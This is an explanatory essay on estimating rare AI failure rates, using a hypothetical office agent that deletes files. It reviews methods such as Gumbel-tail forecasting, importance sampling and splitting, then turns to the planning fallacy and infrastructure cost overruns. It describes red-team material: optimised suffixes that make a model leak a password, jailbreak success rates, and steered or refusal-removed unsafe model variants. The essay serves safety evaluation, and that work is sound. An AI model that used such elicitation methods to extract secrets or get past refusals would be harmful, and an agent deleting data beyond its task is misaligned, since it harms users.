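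The forecasts can help choose between options even when the exact figures are unreliable. A red team, which attacks a model before release, might have to choose between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The method picked the option that led to the more dangerous query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that wins more often. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the method was right 79% of the time.

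The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the trials, while going from 1,000 requests to 10 million sessions is a 10,000-fold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since this means extending the same line, but a bend too slight to notice over the first thousandfold increase could matter a great deal at larger scales. They also drew trial and deployment queries from the same source, whereas in real deployments attackers adapt and users find new uses. All the models date from 2024, and the method gives no margin of error with its forecasts.

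### Why the forecasts are usually too high

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out mathematically where the errors come from and found that the method tends to over-predict even when the scores follow a perfectly straight line.

One cause is how the method estimates the rarity of each score in the trial. It assumes that about 1 query in 1,000 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores, but for random scores the average on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,800. Its estimate for the tenth-highest score is much closer, at 1 in 100 instead of about 1 in 105. The method therefore underestimates how much rarer the highest score is than the tenth-highest, which makes the line climb too fast.

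The direction of the fit adds to this, because the method fits the logarithm of the share to the score and then solves for the score. Unless the ten points lie exactly on a line, this makes the forecast score climb faster than it would if the method fitted the score directly. A smaller effect works the other way, because the method takes the forecast for N queries at a rarity of 1 in N, and the worst of N queries is typically rarer than that.

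The net bias grows with the distance of the extrapolation. For ten scores and a straight tail, Schwarzer and Niekum's formula implies that the average forecast for a deployment 100 times as large as the trial would be right for one 460 times as large. On the example's line, increasing the number of requests from 100,000 to 460,000 raises the worst request's elicitation probability from 1.7% to 4.4%. For a deployment 10,000 times as large as the trial, like the office agent's, the average forecast would be right for one about 200,000 times as large.

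Over-prediction is the safer error, but it could lead the firm to hold back an acceptable agent. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the average bias, for example by reading the line at a less extreme rarity, but individual forecasts would still be scattered. At the sizes used in one of their experiments, no comparable method based on the same ten scores could reduce the mean squared error by more than about half.

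Real tails may also curve. If high scores become rare faster than the line predicts, the forecast overestimates by even more. If they become rare more slowly, the curvature partly cancels the overestimate, and strong curvature can make the forecast too low.

### When a rare kind of failure is missing from the trial

The most dangerous error occurs when the launch includes a rare type of query that the trial missed. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 asks the office agent to tidy a folder that two offices share, and half of these requests end in a deletion. A trial of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of including none. Its ten highest scores would then come from ordinary requests and could form a perfectly straight line, so the firm would see no sign of the problem in the fit. A month of 10 million sessions would include 1,000 of the dangerous requests, which would cause about 500 deletions, compared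 with the 13 forecast from the line.

In a test of this kind, Schwarzer and Niekum gave a small language model a one-word password and told it never to reveal the word. Most of the prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract the password, but about 0.3% ended in a string of text that an automated search had optimised to make the model leak it. A trial of 44 prompts usually included none of these optimised attacks, while a deployment of 891 included about three. In a harder version of the test, the forecast for one password was 10 orders of magnitude too low.

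The problem also occurs outside artificial mixtures. Schwarzer and Niekum also used WildChat prompts labeled toxic, and scored each by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an item from a list of obscene words. The method under-predicted for all eleven models they tested. The office firm therefore cannot count on a safety margin from the fact that the method usually over-predicts. The firm would do better to list the unusual situations it expects at launch and measure some requests of each kind.

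### Training a model to fail more predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small trial and a large deployment, fit the line to the trial, and measure how far its predictions are from the highest deployment scores. They train the model to reduce the squared error, which they call the forecastability loss.

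Without constraints, this training often made models more predictable by making them more dangerous, because a forecast that is too high becomes more accurate when the true risk rises. The researchers therefore blocked any part of an update that would raise a prompt's risk. They also penalised changes to the model's other behaviour.

In the password game, training a model of 0.6 billion parameters on the forecastability loss cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen in training. The highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. Ordinary training directly against leaks made the model similarly safe but did more damage to its other behaviour. Models trained on the forecastability loss answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, compared with at most 9 for models trained directly against leaks. In a second experiment, where a program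 had to cross a small grid while avoiding traps, the squared error fell 14-fold, about the same as with direct training.

Some of this gain comes from lowering and compressing all the highest risks, which reduces the error without bringing the scores any closer to a straight line. On the harder password prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were worse for the trained model than for the original after they adjusted for the compression. A gentler version of the training, which kept the risks closer to their original values, improved forecasts by a smaller factor of 4.4, or 3.5 after the adjustment. On the WildChat prompts, the factor was about 3.2 with or without the adjustment.

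The training also depends on knowing what the rare failures look like. The final test used new passwords, but the optimised attacks were the same kind as those used in training. If the office firm had never thought of folders shared between offices, it could not have included them in the training. Schwarzer and Niekum describe both experiments as deliberately small and leave naturally occurring rare failures for later work.

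### Many attempts at the same task

The Gumbel-tail method is designed for a launch with many different queries, but some tasks recur. A user may have the office agent tidy the same folder every night, and an attacker may send the same jailbreak thousands of times. If the model fails on each attempt with probability p, then by the earlier formula the chance of at least one failure in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average of this chance over a set of tasks is called pass@k. Researchers mostly use it to measure how often a model solves a problem when given k tries, but in a safety test a "pass" is a successful attack or another failure.

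To predict pass@k, the firm has to know how the risk varies between tasks as well as the average rate for single attempts. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 nightly tidy-ups ends in a deletion. If every folder has the same risk, 63% of folders will have had a deletion after 1,000 nights. If 1 folder in 100 has a 10% risk each night and the rest have none, the figure will be 1%.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual way of extrapolating, which fits a straight line to pass@k against k on logarithmic axes. The fitted points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are not independent. The relationship may also become straight only at values of k beyond the data. In tests, the fitted lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

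Instead, Kazdan and colleagues assume that the tasks' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts of failures most likely. With B for the beta function, the forecast is then

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

If α is 0.1 and β is 99.9, the average risk of a single attempt is again 1 in 1,000, but pass@k for 1,000 attempts is about 21%, between the two extremes above. The forecast for large k depends mainly on how many tasks have probabilities close to zero. The researchers therefore give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. In a safety test, these are the tasks on which the model has failed least often.

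Kazdan and colleagues tested the approach on harmful requests, mathematics problems and programming problems, using existing records of 10,000 attempts at each. They used roughly 1 to 100 attempts per problem to predict the results for up to 1,000. Their forecasts were the most accurate overall, but they found it hard to isolate how much the choice of tasks had contributed on this data. They could not check success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000, well above the failure rates the office firm cares about.

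This approach also requires some failures in the trial. If there are none, the best-fitting beta distribution puts all the probabilities at practically zero, so it predicts that failures will never occur. The Gumbel-tail method avoids this problem only if the firm can measure elicitation probabilities too small to produce failures in the trial.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that a task's failure probability stays fixed, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who rewrites a jailbreak after each refusal. It wouldn't apply to the nightly tidy-ups either if each run changed the folder, because a file the agent misplaced on Monday could make a deletion on Tuesday more likely.

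## Estimating a rare failure by making it more frequent

The Gumbel-tail method needs the elicitation probabilities of many requests, including some too small to measure by running each request a few thousand times. Suppose that on one request to tidy last year's project files, the office agent deletes something it shouldn't in 1 of 10,000 runs. Even 10,000 runs of the request could easily show no deletions. It would take fewer runs to alter the agent so that it deletes data often, count the deletions, and calculate how often the unaltered agent would do the same. The firm would use the altered agent only for this measurement and would never release it.

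### Importance sampling

With n plain runs and a true failure rate p, the standard error of the estimate, as a share of the rate itself, is

relative error = √((1 − p) / (n × p))

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a relative error of 10% takes about 1 million runs, which would contain about 100 deletions.

Importance sampling draws from an altered process and weights each result back to the original one. Dorman and colleagues give the weight as

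weight = probability of the output in the original process / its probability in the altered process

An output that the alteration makes 1,000 times as likely gets a weight of one-thousandth. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failing outputs divided by the number of runs. The estimate is correct on average because multiplying an output's altered probability by its weight gives its original probability. This holds only if the altered process can produce every failure that the original can.

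In the ideal case, the alteration makes every way of deleting data exactly 1,000 times as likely, and the altered agent deletes data in 10% of runs. In 900 runs the firm would see about 90 deletions, each with a weight of 0.001. The weights sum to about 0.09, and dividing by 900 gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original agent. The relative error now depends on the altered rate of 10%, so 900 runs give the same relative error as 1 million runs of the original agent.

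A perfect process would produce only failures, in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would be enough to find p. But constructing such a process requires already knowing p, so practical designs can only approximate it.

Weights are easy to calculate for a language model, because the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) and the probability of an output is the product of these. However, the tester needs the token probabilities from both the original and altered models, which outsiders often cannot get. The weights of long outputs can also differ enormously, so a few of them may determine the whole estimate. For example, if the altered model makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, it makes the whole output about 14,000 times as likely.

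### Unsafe versions of the same model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues alter the model by activation steering. This method shifts the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a direction associated with harmful answers. It requires no training, and the tester can choose how strongly to steer.

Steering too strongly produces outputs that the original model would almost never write, which makes the weights erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore let the steered model write only the first part of some answers and the original model write the rest. Once the original model takes over, each token changes both probabilities by the same factor, so only the first part affects the weight. They try several altered versions on a subset of the queries, then use the most promising one on all the queries.

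On benchmarks of misuse and misalignment, the estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no failure about 95% of the time. This saving is useful but far below the 1,100-fold saving in the ideal example, presumably because real weights vary.

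Dorman and colleagues change the probabilities of whole outputs instead of steering the model. They choose a measurable property, such as how hard a text is to read, and favour outputs with extreme values of it. To generate these outputs, they repeatedly cut a text, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that makes outputs appear as often as the biased probabilities specify. They then combine samples drawn with several strengths of bias. They demonstrate the method on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and warn that such methods can require too much computation to be practical for large models.

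### Concentrating on failure-prone inputs

The tester can also change the model's tasks instead of the model. Suppose again that unauthorised deletions happen only in shared folders, which account for 10% of sessions at launch. If the firm makes them 90% of its test sessions, it counts each shared-folder session as one-ninth of a session and every other session as nine. It finds nine times as many deletions per session tested, so it needs about one-ninth as many sessions for the same precision. With the same weighting, a developer can replay risky conversations more often than they occur and still estimate their effect on the overall rate.

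Kim and colleagues automate the search for risky inputs with the cross-entropy method. Their inputs are school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can be swapped, giving about 100,000 variants of each. They draw a batch of variants at random, note which the model gets wrong, and make the names and numbers in those variants more likely in the next batch. After ten rounds, they mix the resulting distribution with the original one. If 10% of the mixture comes from the original, no weight can exceed 10.

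The savings ranged from nothing to a factor of 156. The largest was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem where 81% of its failures involved an area of 35 (it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong). The method saved almost nothing on another problem, where the same model failed in 2.6% of variants, because the failures were more spread out. Kim and colleagues reported the best settings for each case, which a tester could not know in advance.

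The factor of 156 was for answers chosen by a vote of 16. With a vote of four, which filters out fewer occasional errors, the saving on the same problem almost disappeared. Kim and colleagues expect their method to be less effective without a vote, which is how it would be used on the office agent. The method also has to find some failures by plain sampling first, because until a batch contains one, it has nothing to learn from and keeps drawing from the original distribution.

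### Splitting promising partial outputs

Splitting methods run the original model on the original request but use more of the computation on runs that seem to be heading for a failure. Suppose the firm starts 1,000 sessions, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and pauses them halfway. In ten of them, the agent has selected a folder that the user did not mention. The firm copies these until it has 500, and thins out the other 990 to 500. The ten sessions had a total weight of 0.01, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. If 5 of the 500 copies end in a deletion and no other session does, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

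Copying half-finished sessions does not bias the estimate, because the total weight of each group stays the same. But the copies share their first halves, so 500 copies made from ten sessions are less informative than 500 separate sessions. For an agent, the firm must also copy the state of its files and tools at the point where the session paused.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply this to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They pause generation at regular intervals and regroup the partial outputs each time. They prove that the estimate is correct on average for any choice of groups, but its precision depends heavily on that choice. Early in an answer, a harmfulness score is a poor predictor of how the answer will end, so they group by the model's internal activations first and switch to the score later.

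The test used a model of 33 million parameters that wrote a toxic continuation of one children's story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best grouping did as well as plain sampling with about 2.2 times as many samples. Grouping by the score alone did only as well as plain sampling with 0.38 times as many samples. Random grouping did only as well as plain sampling with 0.18 times as many, and it gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Even with the best grouping, estimates typically varied between runs by more than the rate itself.

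Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method on the same story. Judging by the spread of its estimates, it was less precise than plain sampling. The method may suit larger models better, and Liu and colleagues may not have tuned it as well as its developers would. On three kinds of jailbreak against Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues' method had average errors of 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the steered model, but each figure comes from only five runs.

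Splitting also works better when the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their samples, their splitting estimates for the widest definition were within about 14% of the reference. Estimates from samples of processes designed around the narrower definition were about 60% too low. If the office firm later decides to count overwritten files as deletions, a process that it altered only to delete folders may never have overwritten a file.

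### Interpolating between a safe and an unsafe model

Logit-path extrapolation uses two versions of a model, the original and one that fails often. At each token, the tester takes a weighted average of the two models' logits, the raw scores that determine how likely each token is. The original's weight, α, ranges from 0 (only the version that fails often) to 1 (only the original). As α rises, failures become rarer, and once the failure rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls in a roughly straight line. The tester measures the rate at several values of α where failures are still common, then extends the line to α = 1 to estimate the original's failure rate.

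The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and a version they had modified so that it no longer tended to refuse. They took harmful requests that the original model had never complied with in 100 runs. The task was to identify which of these it complied with at least once in 100,000 runs. Interpolation did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs.

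The factor of 30 therefore measures how well the method sorts requests, and a method can sort them well while getting the rates wrong. Interpolation also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling used only the fully unsafe version. Angell and colleagues recommend using a milder version selected for the purpose.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one point on such a line. They compare a model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then reverse the change and continue past the earlier model until failures are common. They choose how far to go by measuring how much the outputs change, which requires no failure labels, and then label 1,024 outputs at the chosen point.

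The slope of the line comes from the failures themselves. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope of its logarithm is the average, over the failures observed, of how fast each one's log-probability changes with the strength of the alteration. With P* for the failure rate at the chosen strength α*, and s for the slope, the forecast at any other strength β is

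log P(β) = log P* + (β − α*) × s

Of 41 forecasts, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by plain sampling, for rates down to a few in 100,000. All 41 forecasts were for short pieces of code written by versions of Qwen3-8B.

### When the altered process misses a route to failure

A commenter illustrated the main weakness of logit-path extrapolation with a model that calls the user a buffoon in 1 of 100,000 runs and a numbskull in 1 of 1 million. The unsafe version of the model often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". As the tester mixes in more of the unsafe version, only "numbskull" becomes more common. Extrapolating back to the original model therefore gives an insult rate of 1 in 1 million, when the true rate is 11 times as high.

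The commenter suggested capping how far the unsafe version can raise any token's probability above the original's. The developers liked the idea but replied that it was closer to importance sampling than to their method. They did not address the insults in that reply, and switching to importance sampling would not remove the problem.

Suppose the altered model says "numbskull" in half of its runs and "buffoon" in 1 of 1 million. A batch of 1,000 runs has a 99.9% chance of containing no "buffoon". In such a batch, each of the 500 or so runs with "numbskull" has a weight of 2 in 1 million, which gives an estimate of 1 in 1 million and a 95% interval of about 0.94 to 1.06 in 1 million. The interval is narrow because it reflects only the variation among the insults observed. In the remaining 1 batch in 1,000, a single "buffoon" has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to 1%, about 900 times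 the true rate of 11 in 1 million. The estimates average out to the true rate over many batches, even though almost every batch gives a wrong estimate.

Reichherzer and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. For each coding task, they measured coverage, the share of failures in plain sampling whose code also appeared among the altered model's failures. They made a forecast by extrapolation, another by reweighting the same outputs, and a third by reweighting outputs from a separately chosen alteration. The last three columns show each estimate divided by the rate from plain sampling, so 1 is perfect:

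| Failure rate in plain sampling | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting, same outputs | Reweighting, separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 1.9 in 10,000 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

In the first row, the altered model produced none of the code that caused the original model's failures. Reweighting its outputs gave about 1% of the true rate, with a 95% interval that ended at 2%. In the second row, one rare failure with a large weight made the estimate 11 times too high. When coverage was nearly complete, reweighting was usually more accurate than extrapolation.

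Extrapolation was more accurate when coverage was poor, but the third row shows that its estimates can also be far too low. Reichherzer and colleagues altered the model in only one way, and they acknowledge that steering might have produced some of the missing failures.

### Estimating a rate without finding a failure

All these methods depend on producing failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the chance of a catastrophe even when nobody can find an input that causes one. Suppose a harmful action requires 20 internal features of a model to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active together is 10^(−40), which can be calculated without seeing it happen. The hard part is knowing how the features depend on one another. The centre admitted that its methods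 had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this into a test called low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a small language model will rank a particular token first on inputs from a precisely defined random source, when this happens too rarely to measure by ordinary sampling. They checked the estimates by running about 4 billion inputs from each source. One method splits each input's activations into two parts and recombines the parts across inputs, so that 1,000 inputs yield a million artificial combinations. This method treats the two parts as independent, but importance sampling did better overall.

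In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to the model's activations instead. They divide one very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in a billion can be divided into nine steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. At each step, they keep the activations closest to producing the target token and generate more like them. This method can estimate the probability of an event that no known input causes, but its accuracy depends on how well a fitted formula describes the model's real activations. They tested it on models with up to four layers.

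*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) goes further, with a method that runs no inputs. The method starts from a formula for the inputs and calculates how the averages, correlations and finer details of the activations change from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer.

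However, these were simple networks with random weights, and their inputs were drawn from a bell curve. The office agent is a trained model, and no formula describes what its users will ask for. For now, the firm cannot use this work to estimate how often its agent will delete data.

### How to score an estimator

Before it relies on any of these methods, the firm could try several on failures whose rates it already knows. The winner may depend on how it scores the errors. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1 million. Four scoring rules, for which lower is better, give these penalties:

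| Scoring rule | Estimate of zero | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (in units of 10^(−12)) | 1 | 0.8 | 81 |
| Squared error of the base-10 logarithm | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| Itakura–Saito | infinite | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, near-symmetric setting | about 1,100 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Ordinary squared error is a bad way to score these estimates because it barely penalises an estimate of zero. The logarithmic rule treats a tenfold error the same in either direction, while Itakura–Saito, which Wu and Hilton used, penalises underestimates more. Both become infinite at zero, so a single estimate of zero makes it impossible to compare averages. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

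Parulekar and Liu designed the Shifted-Power Bregman rule to give zero a large but finite penalty. With q for the true rate and p for the estimate, the penalty before scaling is

penalty = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite, and α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. At α = 1.5 the rule is almost symmetric, and at α = 2 it is close to the Itakura–Saito divergence. Parulekar and Liu multiply the result by q^(α − 2) so that a tenfold error is penalized about equally at any true rate.

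This choice changed which method won in their own tests. When underestimates and overestimates were penalised equally, their splitting method beat Wu and Hilton's recombination method on two of three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised more heavily, recombination won, because it tends to estimate too high. The office firm should decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate before it sees which method wins.

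### What a reviewer should check

The most useful check is to compare the method with plain sampling on failures common enough for both to measure. If about 1 in 1,000 runs fails, 100,000 plain runs give about 100 failures and estimate the rate with a relative error of about 10%. Passing this check doesn't prove that the method works for rarer failures, but a method that doesn't pass should not be used for them.

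The comparison is informative only if the reference rate is based on enough failures. Liu and colleagues' reference rate for the toxic story came from about 13 failures in about a million samples, so its standard error is about 28%. Some of their estimates differ from it by 1% and others by 4%, but the reference rate is too imprecise to show which are better. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean error of 2.6% for a splitting method on jailbreaks, but its reference rates had an average margin of error of about 28%.

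The reviewer should also check that the altered agent produces every kind of failure found in the firm's incident reports and blocked attempts, such as deleted folders, overwritten files and emptied archives. Altering the agent in more than one way, or applying two methods to the same outputs, helps because the tester can compare the estimates. In the first row of the coverage table, extrapolation and reweighting differ by a factor of 100, which would have warned a tester with no plain-sampling result that at least one estimate was wrong. In the third row, all three estimates are far too low, so agreement between methods is weaker evidence than disagreement.

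Another sign of trouble is an estimate that depends on a few large weights. The tester can calculate the effective number of failures as the square of the sum of their weights, divided by the sum of their squared weights. This gives 90 for 90 equal weights, but almost exactly 1 for the batch of about 500 insults that includes one "buffoon". The check cannot reveal a route to failure that never appeared. The tester can also repeat the whole procedure many times, as Kim and colleagues did with 100 sets of samples, to see how often the intervals contain a rate known from plain sampling.

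A single grading error can make the estimate far too high. In the ideal example, a real deletion has a weight of 0.001, but a session without a deletion has a weight of about 1.1, because the altered agent produces such sessions slightly less often than the original. If the grader wrongly flags one session without a deletion in 900 runs, it adds about 12 in 10,000 to the estimate, which is 12 times the true rate. A person should therefore check every flagged session with a large weight.

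Any estimate of how much work a method saves should include the work of finding the altered process. On short pieces of code, Reichherzer and colleagues labelled about 14,000 outputs but generated about 50,000. For the reweighting method they used as a comparison, they generated and labelled about 56,000. Their method saves a lot of work if people label the outputs, but much less if an automatic test labels them and most of the work is running the model.

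Even if an estimate passes these checks, the firm should report it next to the upper bound from runs of the unaltered agent. Suppose the altered agent gives an estimate of 1 deletion in 1 million runs of a request, and the unaltered agent has run the same request 30,000 times without a deletion. A route to deletion that the altered agent missed could still cause up to 1 deletion in 10,000 runs.

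## Why plans and pilots promise too much

The office firm's launch plan includes estimates of how often the agent deletes data, but it also includes forecasts that the team did not calculate: how many mistaken deletions users will stop at the confirmation message, how many lost files users will restore themselves, and how quickly engineers will repair a fault. Optimism bias can distort these forecasts, and a successful pilot can make the bias worse.

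### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department that they published as a journal article in 1979, described what they called the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long a project will take even when they know that their earlier projects ran late. The two psychologists put this down to the kind of information planners use. A planner who takes the inside view reasons from the plan, estimating each step and adding up the results. One who takes the outside view asks how long similar projects usually took. (Kahneman and Tversky wrote of an "internal" and an "external" approach.)

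The inside view produces low estimates because planners leave out obstacles that are each unlikely. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or unusual weather. If a project faces ten independent obstacles with a 10% chance each, at least one will occur 65% of the time. Planners who add a margin for delays usually add too little because they stay too close to their original estimate. The outside view avoids this error because it uses past delays, including those caused by obstacles nobody foresaw.

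In the first of five studies in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished before the researchers stopped keeping records had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. Only 29.7% of all 37 students met their own best estimate. Fewer than half finished by the date they gave when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could.

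The predictions were still informative. Students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A team's forecasts could likewise rank several versions of the office agent correctly yet be too low for all of them.

In the second study, students predicted when they would finish ordinary tasks such as an essay or a bicycle repair. The academic tasks took 10.7 days on average instead of the predicted 5.8. The students were 74% confident of finishing these on time, but only 37% of the tasks were. Telling some students that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, so they were probably not just trying to make a good impression. The error was smaller in a third study, where students stated their deadlines before predicting and the tasks took 7.1 days instead of the predicted 6.0.

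In the third study, students also thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts concerned their plans, 3% possible problems ahead, and 7% their own past experience. When the researchers asked about earlier predictions that had failed, students tended to blame passing circumstances that had little to do with the next task. In a fourth study, the bias disappeared when the researchers had students connect their past experience to the prediction. In a fifth, people who predicted someone else's completion time overestimated it. The office firm could therefore ask an engineer from another team for a second forecast, though that engineer may be too pessimistic.

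### Forecasts for railways and roads

The same kind of error that makes a thesis late also appears in projects worth billions. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared actual construction costs with the estimates available at the decision to build, for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects, and by 28% on average. Their later paper, *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), compared actual with forecast traffic in the first year of operation for 27 rail and 183 road projects.

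| Forecast | Average result compared with forecast |
|---|---|
| Cost of rail projects | 45% higher |
| Cost of bridges and tunnels | 34% higher |
| Cost of roads | 20% higher |
| Rail passengers | 51% lower |
| Road traffic | 9.5% higher |

A rail line with the average cost overrun and the average passenger shortfall would cost about three times as much per passenger as its planners had promised. The shortfall figure leaves out two German lines that carried far more people than forecast. With them, the average is 39.5%. Road traffic forecasts were off by more than 20% in half of the projects, but almost as many were too high as too low. There was no sign that cost estimates had improved over 70 years or traffic forecasts over 30.

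### Honest error, deception or selection

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl concluded in 2002 that the cost estimates were best explained by strategic misrepresentation, meaning that promoters lied to make projects look better than they expected them to be and so win approval. They argued that honest errors would fall on both sides of the true cost and would shrink as forecasters gained experience. They rejected optimism as the main cause because a whole profession was unlikely to go 70 years without learning from its mistakes.

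Flyvbjerg and colleagues also had some direct testimony from Martin Wachs's interviews with people involved in planning American public transport. Planners, engineers and economists repeatedly told Wachs that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. His sample was small, however, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not claim final proof that lying was the main cause.

The case against optimism as an explanation for forecasting errors is weaker than it looks. Kahneman and Tversky compared errors of intuition to visual illusions, which remain convincing even to people who know about them. The students in Buehler and colleagues' research had an explanation ready for each past failure, and a forecaster who did the same could learn little from decades of experience. Honest errors can also share a direction. Danish traffic forecasters assumed that the fall in driving after the oil crises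 of the 1970s would last, so their forecasts for many roads were too low when traffic recovered.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that a bias can appear even if no forecaster is biased. Suppose the estimates for all proposed projects are right on average, but each is somewhat too high or too low. The government builds the projects that look cheapest for what they offer. This favors projects whose costs were underestimated, so the average project that gets built costs more than its estimate, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Nobody finds out about the overestimates, because those projects are not built.

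Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated the effect of selection using 461 projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefit to cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of about 30%, the selected projects had average cost overruns of about 15% and benefits overstated by a similar amount. When it was 50%, both figures were about 30%. Earlier studies had found average overruns between 0% and 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of the size people observe. The simulation cannot show that selection did cause the observed overruns, and Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception also occurs.

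Other critics fault the comparison itself, because the project that gets built often differs from the one in the estimate. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), called the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy that ignores how large projects come about. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (2019), argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy in transport rests on artefacts of method.

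The measured size of cost overruns in Swedish infrastructure projects depends heavily on the planning stage used as the starting point. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) followed 292 investments through successive national plans. Projects that moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next became 28% more expensive on average, whereas costs rose only about 7% after the go-ahead for construction. A minority of projects with very large increases accounted for most of the rise. Eliasson, who is affiliated with the Swedish Transport Administration, thinks the root problem is that governments almost never cancel a project once it is in the plan, even if it has become poor value.

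Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right baseline depends on the question. Someone judging a contractor should use the contract price, but someone asking whether decision-makers were well informed should use the budget they saw when they decided. They admitted that their sample was not representative and argued that this made the overruns look smaller than they are, because managers of bad projects have reason to withhold data. They have the better argument about the baseline, and it applies to the office firm. If the firm approves the launch based on a forecast of 10 deletions a month, a feature added later does not make that forecast any more useful to the person who relied on it.

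### Evidence that would tell the causes apart

An average overrun cannot settle the dispute, since every explanation predicts one. They differ in what else one should find:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Honest optimism | Private forecasts are as favourable as public ones, and people with no stake in the project make less favourable ones |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Private forecasts are worse than public ones, and the gap grows when approval depends on the forecast |
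| Selection | Forecasts for all candidates, including rejected ones, are right on average |
| Changes of scope | Most of the overrun disappears when someone costs the original design at completion |

Some patterns that look like evidence for one explanation also fit another. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that roads had smaller overruns because much American road money is shared out by formula, which gives officials less reason to understate costs. But when projects don't compete for money, there is also less selection, which would reduce overruns too. Eliasson and Fosgerau derived a test for selection that uses only completed projects. If there is selection and forecast errors simply add to the true value, the projects that turn out worst should have the most inflated forecasts. Deception could produce the same pattern, because promoters of bad projects have the most to hide.

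Changes in the rules are more informative. Eliasson reports that overruns fell sharply in Norway after the government brought in outside reviewers to check early cost estimates. This is evidence against scope changes being the main cause of overruns there, although the reviewers could have removed optimism, deception or random error. The best evidence would be private forecasts written before anyone knew which projects would go ahead, paired with the projects' outcomes. Rejected projects have no outcomes, so a researcher would need some projects that went ahead for reasons unrelated to their forecasts.

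The office firm can easily create part of this record by having each team member write down a private forecast before the launch meeting. If the forecast presented at the meeting is lower than nearly all of the private ones, optimism does not explain the difference.

### Why effects shrink after a pilot

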